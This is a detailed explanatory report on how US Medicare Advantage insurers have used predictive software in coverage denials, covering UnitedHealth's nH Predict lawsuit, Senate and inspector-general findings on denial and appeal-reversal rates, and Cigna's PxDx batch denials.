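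If the plaintiffs prove that nH Predict issued denials without a physician exercising any judgment, the breach is straightforward. The reported staff targets and the company's sworn declarations suggest a harder case, in which a physician reviewed the file but the prediction influenced whether it reached the physician at all. Judge Tunheim has not ruled on whether that would break the promise. Read literally, the promise only requires the right people to make the decision. But someone choosing a health plan would probably take "make decisions" to mean that those people could decide either way. It is doubtful that a coordinator can do so if she risks her job by approving more days.

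The second surviving claim may help the plaintiffs here. It relies on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that courts read into most contracts. The details vary by state, but in general a party may not deprive the other side of the benefit a contract was supposed to provide, even if it follows the contract's wording. That fairly describes what a patient loses under de facto automation. But after Judge Tunheim's clarification, the plaintiffs must connect this claim to a term in the document too.

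### The attempt to split the case

In August 2025, UnitedHealth proposed splitting discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, into two parts. The first would cover only whether the company had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors" to deny nursing-facility care to the named plaintiffs. UnitedHealth would then ask for judgment in its favor, and evidence about other patients would become relevant only if it lost. Because there were only eight named plaintiffs, this would have saved a great deal of money if the company was right about the facts.

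Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who manages the case before trial, refused UnitedHealth's proposed split in the court's *Order* (2025) of September 8. She reasoned that it would produce savings only if UnitedHealth won. If it lost, the plaintiffs would have to go through discovery and a motion for judgment twice. Much of the evidence was also relevant both to the named plaintiffs' claims and to whether they could represent a class, so the parties would keep arguing about which stage a document belonged to. She noted that UnitedHealth had resisted discovery since early in the case and had proposed the split only after Judge Tunheim's partly unfavorable ruling.

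UnitedHealth's wording of the question would also have excluded the coordinators' referrals from the dispute. The court might have decided that question in the company's favor based on eight files with eight physicians' signatures, without any evidence about staff targets.

### What the court ordered and refused

The parties soon disputed the scope of discovery again. On March 9, 2026, Judge Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on seven groups of requests (*Order*, 2026).

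| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What the court refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Policies, procedures and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017, and all documents discussing nH Predict | Records about rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals; a broad request about accepted medical standards |
| The tool | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians, and who developed it | Source code, rules, data and the medical guidelines behind it |
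| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and any projected savings on those claims | Company-wide value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Records of government investigations into nH Predict or other AI used for post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary files for all naviHealth employees |
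| Oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved | Names and contact details of staff who helped decide to issue coverage-ending notices to 300 patients; everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names of staff for every patient in the proposed class |

UnitedHealth did not want to produce anything from before July 1, 2019, when it says it started using nH Predict. Judge Elkins set an earlier start date so that the plaintiffs could compare the company's practices before and after. If managers changed how they evaluated coordinators when the tool arrived, that would be evidence of its operational role, while no change would strengthen the company's account.

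Rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals are excluded because Allysia Druga, the naviHealth vice president, said in a sworn declaration that the company does not use the tool for them. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary.

The discovery order reaches well beyond the eight plaintiffs' medical files, even though the remaining claims concern one sentence in a contract. In *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, Chipman and Graham (2026), two lawyers writing to help other insurers, connected the scope of discovery to that sentence, since the plaintiffs were asking whether the insurer had followed its contractual promises.

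### Why management records may matter more than code

The source code would show how nH Predict turns a questionnaire into an estimate of 17 days, but not what happens to a coordinator whose patient stays for 24. One department could use the program's estimates for planning while another used the same program and enforced its estimates as quotas.

The contract claims do not depend on the tool's accuracy. Letting the tool replace its physicians would break UnitedHealth's promise even if the tool were perfectly accurate, and using a terrible tool would not break it if the physicians ignored the output. The lawsuit's much-quoted allegation of a "90 percent error rate" therefore has little bearing on whether UnitedHealth breached the contract.

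The code would matter more if the software automatically triggered referrals or produced denials. The documents on the tool's design and use should show whether it did, though an expert would normally prefer to check them against the program.

Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records could show what happened to employees who departed from a prediction. Training materials may show what managers told staff to do with the predicted date. If the acquisition papers forecast savings from naviHealth on the assumption that patients would leave on their predicted dates, that would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool merely informs staff. A forecast of savings through better discharge planning would be unremarkable.

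The AI Review Board is UnitedHealth's internal body for overseeing AI. UnitedHealth argued that the board's work was unrelated to a breach of contract, but Judge Elkins found the company's review of nH Predict directly relevant to its alleged conduct. She did not say what the board had examined. The board's records could help the company if they show that it set limits on the tool's use and enforced them. If the board looked only at the quality of the predictions, it may never have considered what managers did with them.

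The order also helps the plaintiffs find witnesses. UnitedHealth said thousands of current and former employees had been involved in ending coverage for members of the proposed class, so Judge Elkins limited the list to staff connected with 300 patients. Unlike STAT's mostly anonymous sources, coordinators who testified would be under oath, and the company's lawyers could question them.

UnitedHealth's main objection was that some of these requests rest on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations. If physicians made every denial by applying Medicare's criteria, it matters little who designed the tool or how the company paid its coordinators. The company also argued that the normal pursuit of profit does not prove bad faith and that courts should require a compelling reason before opening employees' disciplinary records. Judge Elkins accepted part of this, so the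 plaintiffs will not get every employee's file or the group's overall finances. But she left the parties' main dispute, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, for a later stage, and UnitedHealth could not withhold evidence about it by asserting that the tool does not make them.

UnitedHealth had 21 days to comply but asked for more time, citing the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years. Judge Elkins extended the deadline to April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. UnitedHealth then requested another short extension, which the plaintiffs did not oppose, and Judge Elkins granted it in the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). On August 10, UnitedHealth's lawyers wrote that neither side had yet taken any depositions.

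### What a broken promise is worth

Even if the plaintiffs prove a breach, they have to show what it cost them. The obvious measure is what patients paid for care after a denial. But UnitedHealth can reply that a physician would have denied the same stay without nH Predict. To test this, a court would probably have to consider whether each patient's care was medically necessary, which would return the case to the coverage questions that Judge Tunheim said belong to Medicare.

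The plaintiffs also propose a measure of damages they call a "price premium". They say that members paid for a plan in which people make the decisions and received a less valuable one. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), they trace this theory to their original complaint and describe compensation for the breach itself as an alternative. The price-premium theory has the advantage that a court would not need to reopen individual denials.

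Its weakness is that many members pay no premium to their plan, as UnitedHealth points out in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). Medicare covers the cost instead, through monthly payments that depend on the plan's bid. In March 2026 the plaintiffs asked for all the company's bids since 2017, explaining that these contain the calculations behind the final premium. UnitedHealth gives a different reason for the request, saying that the plaintiffs' lawyers described a theory in which the company overstated how much care members would use, so that CMS approved rates that were too high.

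UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which stops a court from awarding damages by second-guessing a rate a regulator has approved. The company says the doctrine applies even when plaintiffs allege fraud, and that the approved "rate" includes the service that goes with it.

The dispute is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that CMS approved a plan with a premium of $40 a month.

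- The plaintiffs might argue that CMS would have approved only $34 if it had known the truth, and claim $6 a month. A court would then be substituting its own rate for the regulator's, which the doctrine forbids.
- They might instead accept that $40 was a fair price for the plan as promised, but argue that a plan without human decisions was worth only $36. They would claim $4 a month for something they paid for and did not get.

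The plaintiffs say their case is of the second kind. They cite *Taqueria El Primo v. Illinois Farmers*, in which Judge Tunheim declined in 2023 to apply the doctrine to insurance practices that the company had not disclosed to its regulator. If he takes the same view here, the strength of the defense will depend largely on what UnitedHealth told CMS about nH Predict. The defense would be weaker if the company told CMS nothing and stronger if it described the tool in detail, but that description would also be new evidence of the role the company gave the tool.

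So far, the court has ruled only on whether UnitedHealth raised the defense in time, not on whether it applies. UnitedHealth said it learned of the theory on April 30, 2026. The plaintiffs replied that they had disclosed a price-premium theory in July 2024, and that the company had told them about the defense in May but waited almost three months to file its motion. On September 1, after a 41-minute hearing, Judge Elkins allowed the defense and gave no written reasons, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). It is now the last of 23 defenses in the company's answer.

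### Where the case stands

As of the September 2026 filings, the court had not ruled on the merits or decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. The *Scheduling Order* (2025) set a deadline of September 18, 2026, for the plaintiffs' class certification motion. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved that deadline to December 31 and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027, four years after the suit began. Those dates may have moved again, because on September 1 Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable.

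Class certification matters because few patients could afford to bring a case like this alone. To get it, the plaintiffs must show that the same evidence can answer important questions for the whole group. UnitedHealth argues that the claims involve "highly individualized facts". That is true of medical necessity, but a staff target or a written procedure could apply to thousands of patients. The rulings on both certification and breach may therefore depend on the management records. Patients suing Cigna over a different automated system reached this stage first. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they asked a California court on October 30 to certify a class of 3 million.

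The delays are especially harmful in this lawsuit because elderly patients may die before it ends. William Hull, one of the named plaintiffs, died on February 13, 2026, and his executors replaced him after *Plaintiffs Motion to Substitute Parties* (2026). By September, five of the eight named plaintiffs were the estates or representatives of people who had died.

### Barrows v. Humana

Humana, which also used naviHealth's services, faces a similar class action. The *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025) summarizes the arguments on both sides. Humana sought dismissal much as UnitedHealth had, arguing that the patients had not finished their appeals, that they had sued the wrong defendant, and that the Medicare Act preempted their claims. The patients replied that they did not need to finish the appeals, that the court should excuse them from any such requirement, and that federal law did not preempt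 their state claims.

By July 2026 the parties in the Humana case were preparing for class certification. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 15 to serve their expert reports, one day after the new deadline in *Lokken*. Humana has also added a defense to its answer, though the plaintiffs in its case agreed to the change.

UnitedHealth owns both the insurer and naviHealth, so it can hardly say that it had no access to the coordinators' targets. Humana, by contrast, was a customer of naviHealth, which its competitor UnitedHealth bought in 2020. If naviHealth's managers pressured staff who reviewed Humana's patients, Humana might not have known. That would be a weak excuse in a contract case, because a company generally remains liable for its promises to customers even when a contractor fails to deliver. But that rule only matters if Humana made its members a comparable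 promise.

### What a contract claim cannot reach

The surviving claims in *Lokken* depend on a particular sentence UnitedHealthcare wrote. If another insurer used the same software, set the same targets and disciplined staff in the same way, but its documents never said who makes the decisions, its members would have no such promise to enforce. A court that enforces only written promises therefore gives insurers a reason to promise less. UnitedHealthcare could change the sentence in future plan documents, for example by adding that staff use predictive tools. That would not affect claims over past denials, but it would make new ones harder to bring without changing how coordinators work.

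The claims do not cover bad decisions by people, either. If a physician considers a case carefully and wrongly denies it, the insurer has kept this promise, and the patient's remedy is to appeal. The managers who set the targets made no promise to patients, so a contract claim does not reach them personally. The parties may also dispute which company made the promise, since UnitedHealth's answer states that affiliates of UnitedHealthcare insured the plaintiffs.

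The plaintiffs have asked for an injunction as well as damages. If they win the injunction, UnitedHealth might be able to comply by rewriting the document instead of the targets. The parties could also settle before trial, and then no court would decide whether a physician who signs a denial under these conditions has made a decision.

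## What Senate investigators and federal auditors found

The evidence about naviHealth so far comes from journalists, former employees and the two sides of a lawsuit. Two federal bodies have also obtained records directly from insurers. In May 2023 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began asking UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS how they handled prior authorization. Its Democratic majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages and published their findings in October 2024. In June 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, published an audit of nursing-facility admissions at 19 companies.

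Both inquiries dealt almost entirely with prior authorization, but most of the dispute over nH Predict is about stays that have already begun. The inquiries' findings do not have the standing of a court's findings.

### Three insurers' denial rates

UnitedHealthcare initially denied 8.7 percent of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all services rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Post-acute care is a small share of what an insurer reviews, so even a large increase in these denials hardly changes the overall rate. CMS did not require insurers to break that rate down by type of care.

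| Initial denial rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, all post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing facilities | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
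| CVS, skilled nursing facilities | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

Given the number of requests, these rates imply that UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials rose from about 22,000 in 2019 to about 75,000 in 2022. Nursing facilities account for roughly 60 percent of the increase. The Senate staff found no sign that members' need for this care had fallen.

The Senate investigators stress that nursing-facility denials accelerated after naviHealth took over the work for UnitedHealthcare in 2021. The timing only partly supports a link, because UnitedHealthcare's denial rate had already almost tripled in 2020. Humana had been a naviHealth customer since 2017, yet it denied a smaller share of nursing-facility requests in 2022 than in 2019. CVS had the highest denial rate of the three insurers every year. UnitedHealthcare's rate rose from unusually low to between those of its two rivals. The rates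 alone are not enough to determine whether naviHealth's software, its reviewers or a change of policy was responsible.

UnitedHealthcare also handled more than four times as many requests for home health care in 2022 as in 2021. The Senate staff suspected that the company was steering patients away from facilities. UnitedHealthcare replied that it had begun to require prior authorization for some home care and that patients had come to prefer recovering at home. The data do not show how many of the home-care patients had first asked for a nursing facility.

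### A model that could only approve

In early 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee that oversees prior authorization considered the HCE Auto Authorization Model. The model sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. The sorting depended on how often the company already denied the service, the potential for fraud and waste, and how much labor automatic approval would save.

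According to the April minutes, testing had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. The explanation given in the minutes was that the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. In May, members worried about the cost of more manual reviews in the Medicare Advantage division, but the committee tentatively approved the model.

The Senate staff acknowledge in a footnote that clinicians still made the denials. But software that can only approve may still raise the denial rate, by changing which cases people look at. Suppose that staff used to wave through 700 of every 1,000 requests and examine the other 300, denying a fifth of them, or 60. The new model approves only 600 and sends 400 to the same reviewers, who again deny a fifth. Denials rise to 80, although the model denied nothing and the reviewers were no stricter. (These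 numbers are invented. The committee's concern about more manual reviews suggests that something like this may have happened.)

The extra denials may have been correct, because the model would have made reviewers more accurate if they had been missing evidence. But reviewers who know the software did not approve a request may also search harder for a reason to refuse it. The minutes do not give the size of the increase or describe an independent check of the new denials, and the Senate staff did not establish that UnitedHealthcare used this model for nursing-facility requests.

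The committee also approved Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, a tool that points reviewers to relevant evidence in a patient's file. According to the minutes, the tool was never a valid basis for approving or denying a case. When members asked about the risk of bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse would verify the evidence. They also heard that the tool cut six to ten minutes from each review. UnitedHealthcare was therefore relying on reviewers to catch the tool's mistakes while spending less time on each case.

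### naviHealth's instructions and the appeals project

The Senate staff's most direct evidence that nH Predict played a part in admissions is a January 2022 presentation that describes a coordinator running the tool to choose a patient's placement. UnitedHealthcare told the staff that the presentation is wrong if it implies that the algorithm decided who was admitted. It is unclear who wrote the notes describing the coordinator's use of the tool.

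An April 2022 instruction barred naviHealth employees who took requests by phone from guiding hospitals and doctors or giving them answers to naviHealth's questions. Such a rule can have an innocent purpose, since coached answers would be useless. But under this rule, a caller who left out an important fact might not learn that it mattered until the request was denied.

UnitedHealthcare staff met in December 2022 to discuss using machine learning on naviHealth's cases. They wanted to collect better clinical information at the start and to identify cases that patients might appeal. An email about the January follow-up meeting noted "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for post-acute care. The stated aim was to make the correct decision early and avoid an appeal.

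The Senate staff suspected that the company wanted to get decisions right mainly for patients who would appeal. That is possible, but past appeals are also the most obvious data for a company trying to find its own mistakes. The company could have used the predictions to review every similar case again, which would help all patients, or to approve only the patients likely to appeal, which would leave the others worse off. The emails record a proposal and do not show which use the group had in mind.

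The Senate staff produced no new document on whether managers made employees follow nH Predict. They cite STAT for the performance targets, so their report does not independently confirm them. They concluded that insurers had applied much of the pressure informally and that it was unlikely to appear "in computer code or official communication", but STAT had found the 1 percent target in a written list of an employee's goals.

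### Savings at CVS and training at Humana

The CVS documents show why an insurer might be cautious about automatic approvals. In October 2022, the company estimated that automating up to 174,000 reviews of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff time, or about $76 per review. It put the savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 per denial. These figures cover all of CVS's insurance, not just Medicare Advantage.

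CVS had tested a model in 2019 that predicted whether its staff would approve an admission. Developers could set it to approve more cases automatically or to save more money. For Medicare Advantage members, the first setting lost more than $400,000 in testing and the second saved about $3.6 million. CVS counted an automatic approval as a mistake if its staff would have denied the request. By that measure, 5.2 percent of the model's post-acute approvals were mistakes, compared with 0.5 percent for ordinary hospital admissions. The developers then suggested automatically approving only 2 percent of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2 percent for Medicare Advantage admissions overall.

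The model could not deny anything, but its designers treated past denials as correct. If some of those denials were wrong, the model would learn to withhold approval from similar patients. CVS began using it in May 2023, and only for nursing facilities.

Another CVS program, Post-Acute Analytics, used AI to monitor patients in nursing facilities and reduce spending on their care. CVS first expected it to save $10 million to $15 million over three years, but raised the projection to $77.3 million within months. The company ended the program in 2023. CVS also told the Senate staff that reviewers could see the results of its automated tools but were not instructed to consult them or base decisions on them.

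A January 2022 email exchange at CVS concerned a goal close to the kind of staff measure at issue in the naviHealth case. A senior employee proposed sending fewer unnecessary cases to doctors. The Senate staff interpreted the manager's reply as tying success partly to how often doctors denied the cases they received. By that measure, a doctor who approved many cases would make the referral system look inefficient.

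Humana is a useful comparison because the Senate staff found no clear evidence about how much it used automation to deny care. Its denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022. In late 2021 the company held two training sessions on these hospitals, each for more than 120 reviewers, whereas sessions in 2020 had involved only seven. The correct answer in both sample cases was to deny admission, and one presentation emphasized the high cost.

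The increase looks smaller against the 2019 rate of 57.3 percent, since Humana suspended some of its reviews during the pandemic. Still, the sessions show that managers can increase denials with a slide presentation and no algorithm. The Senate staff also noticed that Humana's policy used the term "augmented" intelligence for its own systems but "artificial" intelligence for contractors such as naviHealth. They inferred that contractors may have had more freedom to leave people out of decisions, but the difference in wording is weak evidence for that.

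The staff recommended that CMS collect denial data for each type of care and audit insurers whose rates jump. They also wanted the committees that govern insurers' reviews to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing the insurers' staff.

### Two ways of checking denials

A denial rate does not measure how many denials were wrong. For a study published in 2022, the inspector general had experts read a sample of files from 2019. They found that 13 percent of prior authorization denials and 18 percent of payment denials were errors, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022). The causes included clinical criteria outside Medicare's rules, demands for unnecessary documents, and mistakes in manual and computerized reviews. The Senate staff cite the inspector general's estimate that the 13 percent rate would mean 84,812 wrongly denied requests in 2019.

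The second method is to examine what happens when patients appeal. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) applied it to requests to enter a nursing facility in June 2024. The 19 parent companies in the audit covered 29.3 million people, about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a society for clinicians in long-term care. The companies denied 12 percent of the requests, with individual rates from 0.4 to 23 percent. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the denials that were appealed.

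naviHealth processed half of all the requests. It denied 14 percent, compared with 11 percent when insurers did the work themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. On appeal, insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, which means that it stood by about 3 in every 1,000.

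A companion audit covered the more expensive facilities. The table combines KFF's summary of the two audits with the naviHealth rates that Becker's reported. The last column is the share appealed multiplied by the share reversed.

| Facility | Denied | naviHealth denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Known reversals, as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 14% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
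| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 68% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 73% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Known reversals make up a fairly similar share of nursing-facility denials and of the other denials, because patients appealed the others more often but won less often. The 95 percent figure on its own makes nursing-facility denials look far less reliable than the others.

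Insurers also denied 40 percent of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. naviHealth had loosened its written limits on these requests in November 2023, but the 40 percent figure covers all the insurers and their contractors, so it does not show how naviHealth's reviewers used the added discretion.

### Why insurers reverse their own denials

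The outside experts in the 2022 study judged whether each denial was right. In an appeal, by contrast, the insurer reconsiders its own decision and may have new information or other reasons to reverse it.

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, objected that the inspector general had ignored the reasons for the denials. Some may have been administrative, for instance because the facility was outside the plan's network. AHIP also said that reversals often happen because a provider's office later sends information missing from the original request, according to *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026). UnitedHealthcare's emails partly support this, since they show that staff wanted to collect better clinical information before deciding. But either side may be at fault for a missing document, particularly if the insurer's staff are not allowed to tell callers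 what information is needed.

KFF suggests a different reason. Losing at the next level, before the outside reviewer, hurts the plan's star rating for quality. With so few appeals, a plan may lose less by giving in than by risking a lower rating. The Senate staff found a Humana training presentation that also linked outside reversals to star ratings.

Neither reason fully explains why nursing facilities are so different. Requests for rehabilitation hospital stays can also lack documents, and losing those appeals also affects a plan's rating, yet insurers upheld more than half of those denials. Insurers may defend them harder because the stays cost more. Many nursing-facility denials may also have been hard to defend on review.

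Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed to Connole that insurers should have to explain each reversal. That would show whether a denial was wrong from the start or was reversed because of a new document or a change in the patient's condition.

Whatever the reason, an insurer that grants almost every appeal is letting persistence determine who gets care. *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, from the nursing home trade association AHCA/NCAL, reports that patients typically waited six days for an appeal decision and that 17 percent waited at least ten.

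### From 1,000 requests to an error rate

The audited insurers denied 120 of 1,000 requests to enter a nursing facility. Patients or providers appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 20 or 21 of the appeals. They did not appeal the other 98 or so.

The true number of wrong denials depends mostly on those 98. The next table counts every reversal as an error and shows the results under different assumptions about the rest.

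| Share of untested denials that were wrong | Wrong denials | As a share of 120 denials | As a share of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17% | 2.1% |
| One quarter | 45 | 38% | 4.5% |
| One half | 70 | 58% | 7.0% |
| 95 percent, as among appeals | 114 | 95% | 11.4% |

The true figure could be lower than the one in the first row. If half of the reversals happened only because of new documents, the known errors would fall to about 10, or 9 percent of denials.

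People with strong cases probably appeal more often, so the denials that were never appealed would be better founded than those that were. But Yaver points out that older people with cognitive decline have difficulty appealing, and some of them will have strong cases. The 2022 finding of 13 percent suggests a figure nearer the top of the table. That study covered every type of care, though, and the inspector general listed post-acute facilities among the areas where wrongful denials were most likely.

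### The "90 percent error rate"

The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleged that UnitedHealth knew its AI model, nH Predict, had a 90 percent error rate. News stories have since repeated the figure, often as if it came from a test of the model.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* alleges "upon information and belief" that insurers or administrative judges reverse more than 90 percent of denials. Lawyers use that phrase for something their client believes but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation and says the figure appears to come from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

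The complaint's allegation that 90 percent of denials are reversed must refer only to appealed denials, because the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. On these figures, about 2 of every 1,000 denials are reversed, and the other 998 are never tested on appeal.

The complaint takes its 0.2 percent figure from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people under 65, so that figure does not belong in this case either. In Medicare Advantage, patients appeal about 11.5 percent of prior authorization denials, according to KFF figures that Yaver cited, and 18 percent of those for nursing facilities.

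The 2026 audit found that insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's appealed denials, a rate even higher than the plaintiffs' 90 percent figure. This supports the claim that patients who appeal a refused admission nearly always win. It does not show that 90 percent of all denials were wrong, much less that 90 percent of predictions were. Measuring nH Predict's error would require comparing its predicted stays with the care patients turned out to need, including patients whose coverage was never cut off.

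### What the audit tested at naviHealth

The 97 percent figure is doubtful as evidence about nH Predict, although many accounts of the audit treat it as a verdict on the tool. According to the company's sworn account, naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for prior authorization in May 2023, and the audit looked at requests from June 2024. If that account is accurate, the audit tested naviHealth's reviewers and rules 13 months after naviHealth stopped using the tool for these requests.

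The plaintiffs allege that the tool itself recommended refusing admissions, which UnitedHealth denies. The audit would be much more relevant to their case if they could prove that staff kept using the tool after May 2023. The inspector general's summary does not mention nH Predict.

There is little sign that denials fell once the tool was gone. Humana, a naviHealth customer, denied 6.3 percent of nursing-facility requests in 2022 and 13.5 percent in June 2024. The comparison is rough because one figure covers a year and the other a month, and naviHealth may not have handled all of Humana's requests. Still, it does not support the idea that the predictions were the main cause of refused admissions. People following ordinary rules appear able to issue denials that are overturned on appeal.

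Coordinators still use nH Predict for patients already in a facility. The closest evidence for these patients is that the outside reviewer Acentra sided with the patient in 48 percent of Medicare Advantage nursing-facility appeals. That is about half the reversal rate in the audit, and it covers many insurers, some of which may not use such a tool.

Acentra has also said that 90 percent of its nursing-facility appeals come from Medicare Advantage members, who make up 48 percent of the people it serves. Per person, they file almost ten times as many such appeals as people in traditional Medicare. This suggests that early terminations are a particular problem in private plans, whether or not software causes them.

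### Responses and the senators' letters

Snowbeck (2026) reported in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* that UnitedHealth did not comment on the audits when they came out. A CVS spokesperson said the company reviews requests promptly and offers a clear appeals process. In Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, AHIP pointed to the inspector general's earlier estimate that traditional Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary. That estimate is a fair argument for reviewing requests, but it does not explain why insurers grant almost every appeal over nursing facility care.

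The inspector general recommended that CMS collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved, and find out what was going wrong in the initial reviews. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. It had already begun a pilot to collect more detailed data in 2026 and expects to require the information from 2027, though KFF warns that the data will not be available for several years.

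On July 15, 2026, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to the three large insurers, arguing that little had changed since the 2024 Senate report. The audit cannot show that, because its data come from four months before the report appeared. The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), an industry-backed group, said that plans had dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations since 2024. The letter to Humana gives 72 percent as its denial rate for rehabilitation facilities, but according to both Snowbeck and Becker's, that was its rate for long-term care hospitals, and the rate for rehabilitation facilities was 54 percent.

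Answers to the senators' questions would nevertheless fill a large gap in the evidence. In their letter to Humana, reproduced in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, the senators asked how many patients in nursing facilities received notices ending coverage and how long they had stayed by then. They also asked how many patients appealed and won, and how soon those patients received another notice. Decisions to end coverage are the ones nH Predict could still influence. The senators also requested any policies that prevent predictive tools from unduly influencing clinicians, and all complaints about algorithms since January 2023.

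They gave the companies until July 28 to answer. None of the numbered questions directly covers reviewers' performance targets, pay or discipline, although the request for all records on how Humana authorizes post-acute care may be broad enough to include them. LeadingAge (2026), a provider group that had pushed for the audit, noted that both senators also support a bill to require fuller reporting on prior authorization. Two House committees had unanimously approved the bill by July 21.

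## Cigna's PxDx: physicians sign denials in batches

At naviHealth, managers reportedly pressured staff by comparing their results with a prediction. Cigna, another large US insurer, has used software that leaves its physicians even less room to disagree, although nobody has reported a target for agreeing with it. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in the ProPublica investigation *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that Cigna's physicians were signing denials in bulk without opening patients' files.

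### From a billing code to a signed denial

The system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It is much simpler than nH Predict, because it estimates nothing about the patient.

1. A doctor treats a patient and sends Cigna a bill, with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. The software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that procedure.
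3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the software sends the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors. The director signs the denial, and Cigna writes to the patient.

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings in 2010, told ProPublica that paying for a cheap test had made more sense than denying the claim. An ordinary denial passes through a nurse and a medical director, and former executives said processing one can cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx made small denials worthwhile because physicians could sign them in batches.

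In a 2014 internal presentation, Cigna officials estimated that adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to PxDx would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna was then paying every claim for the test without review. Reviewing the claims individually, at a few hundred dollars each, would have cost more than the denials saved, so the savings depended on physicians not giving each claim an ordinary review. The officials acknowledged that the change would create "a negative customer experience", but Cigna went ahead.

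### Where the 1.2 seconds comes from

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. It attributes both figures to internal company documents but does not explain how the average was calculated. In a saved copy of the article by Rucker and colleagues, a counter on the page had reached 6,618 denials after 1 hour, 31 minutes and 55 seconds. That is 1.2 denials per second, or about 0.8 seconds each, so someone may have confused denials per second with seconds per denial.

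The 1.2-second average also doesn't show how long a physician spent on any one claim. A physician who signs 50 denials in a minute may have studied one claim and ignored the other 49. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica it took even less time, "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

The number of denials is better evidence, because it limits how long a director could have spent on each case without relying on the disputed average. Every month, Cigna sends its medical directors a spreadsheet showing how many PxDx cases each has handled. ProPublica reported the totals for three directors for January and February 2022. The last column of the table assumes that each director worked 40 eight-hour days and spent all of that time on PxDx cases.

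| Medical director | Denials in two months | Total time at 1.2 seconds each | Most time available per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 121,000 | 40 hours | 9.5 seconds |
| Second | More than 80,000 | 27 hours | 14 seconds |
| Third | More than 63,000 | 21 hours | 18 seconds |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a doctor would have no time to read a medical record. The calculation assumes that the spreadsheet counted denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

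These figures show how the physicians worked, but not how many of the denials were wrong. If Cigna's list is sound, the denials could be correct even if a physician signed a thousand of them in a minute.

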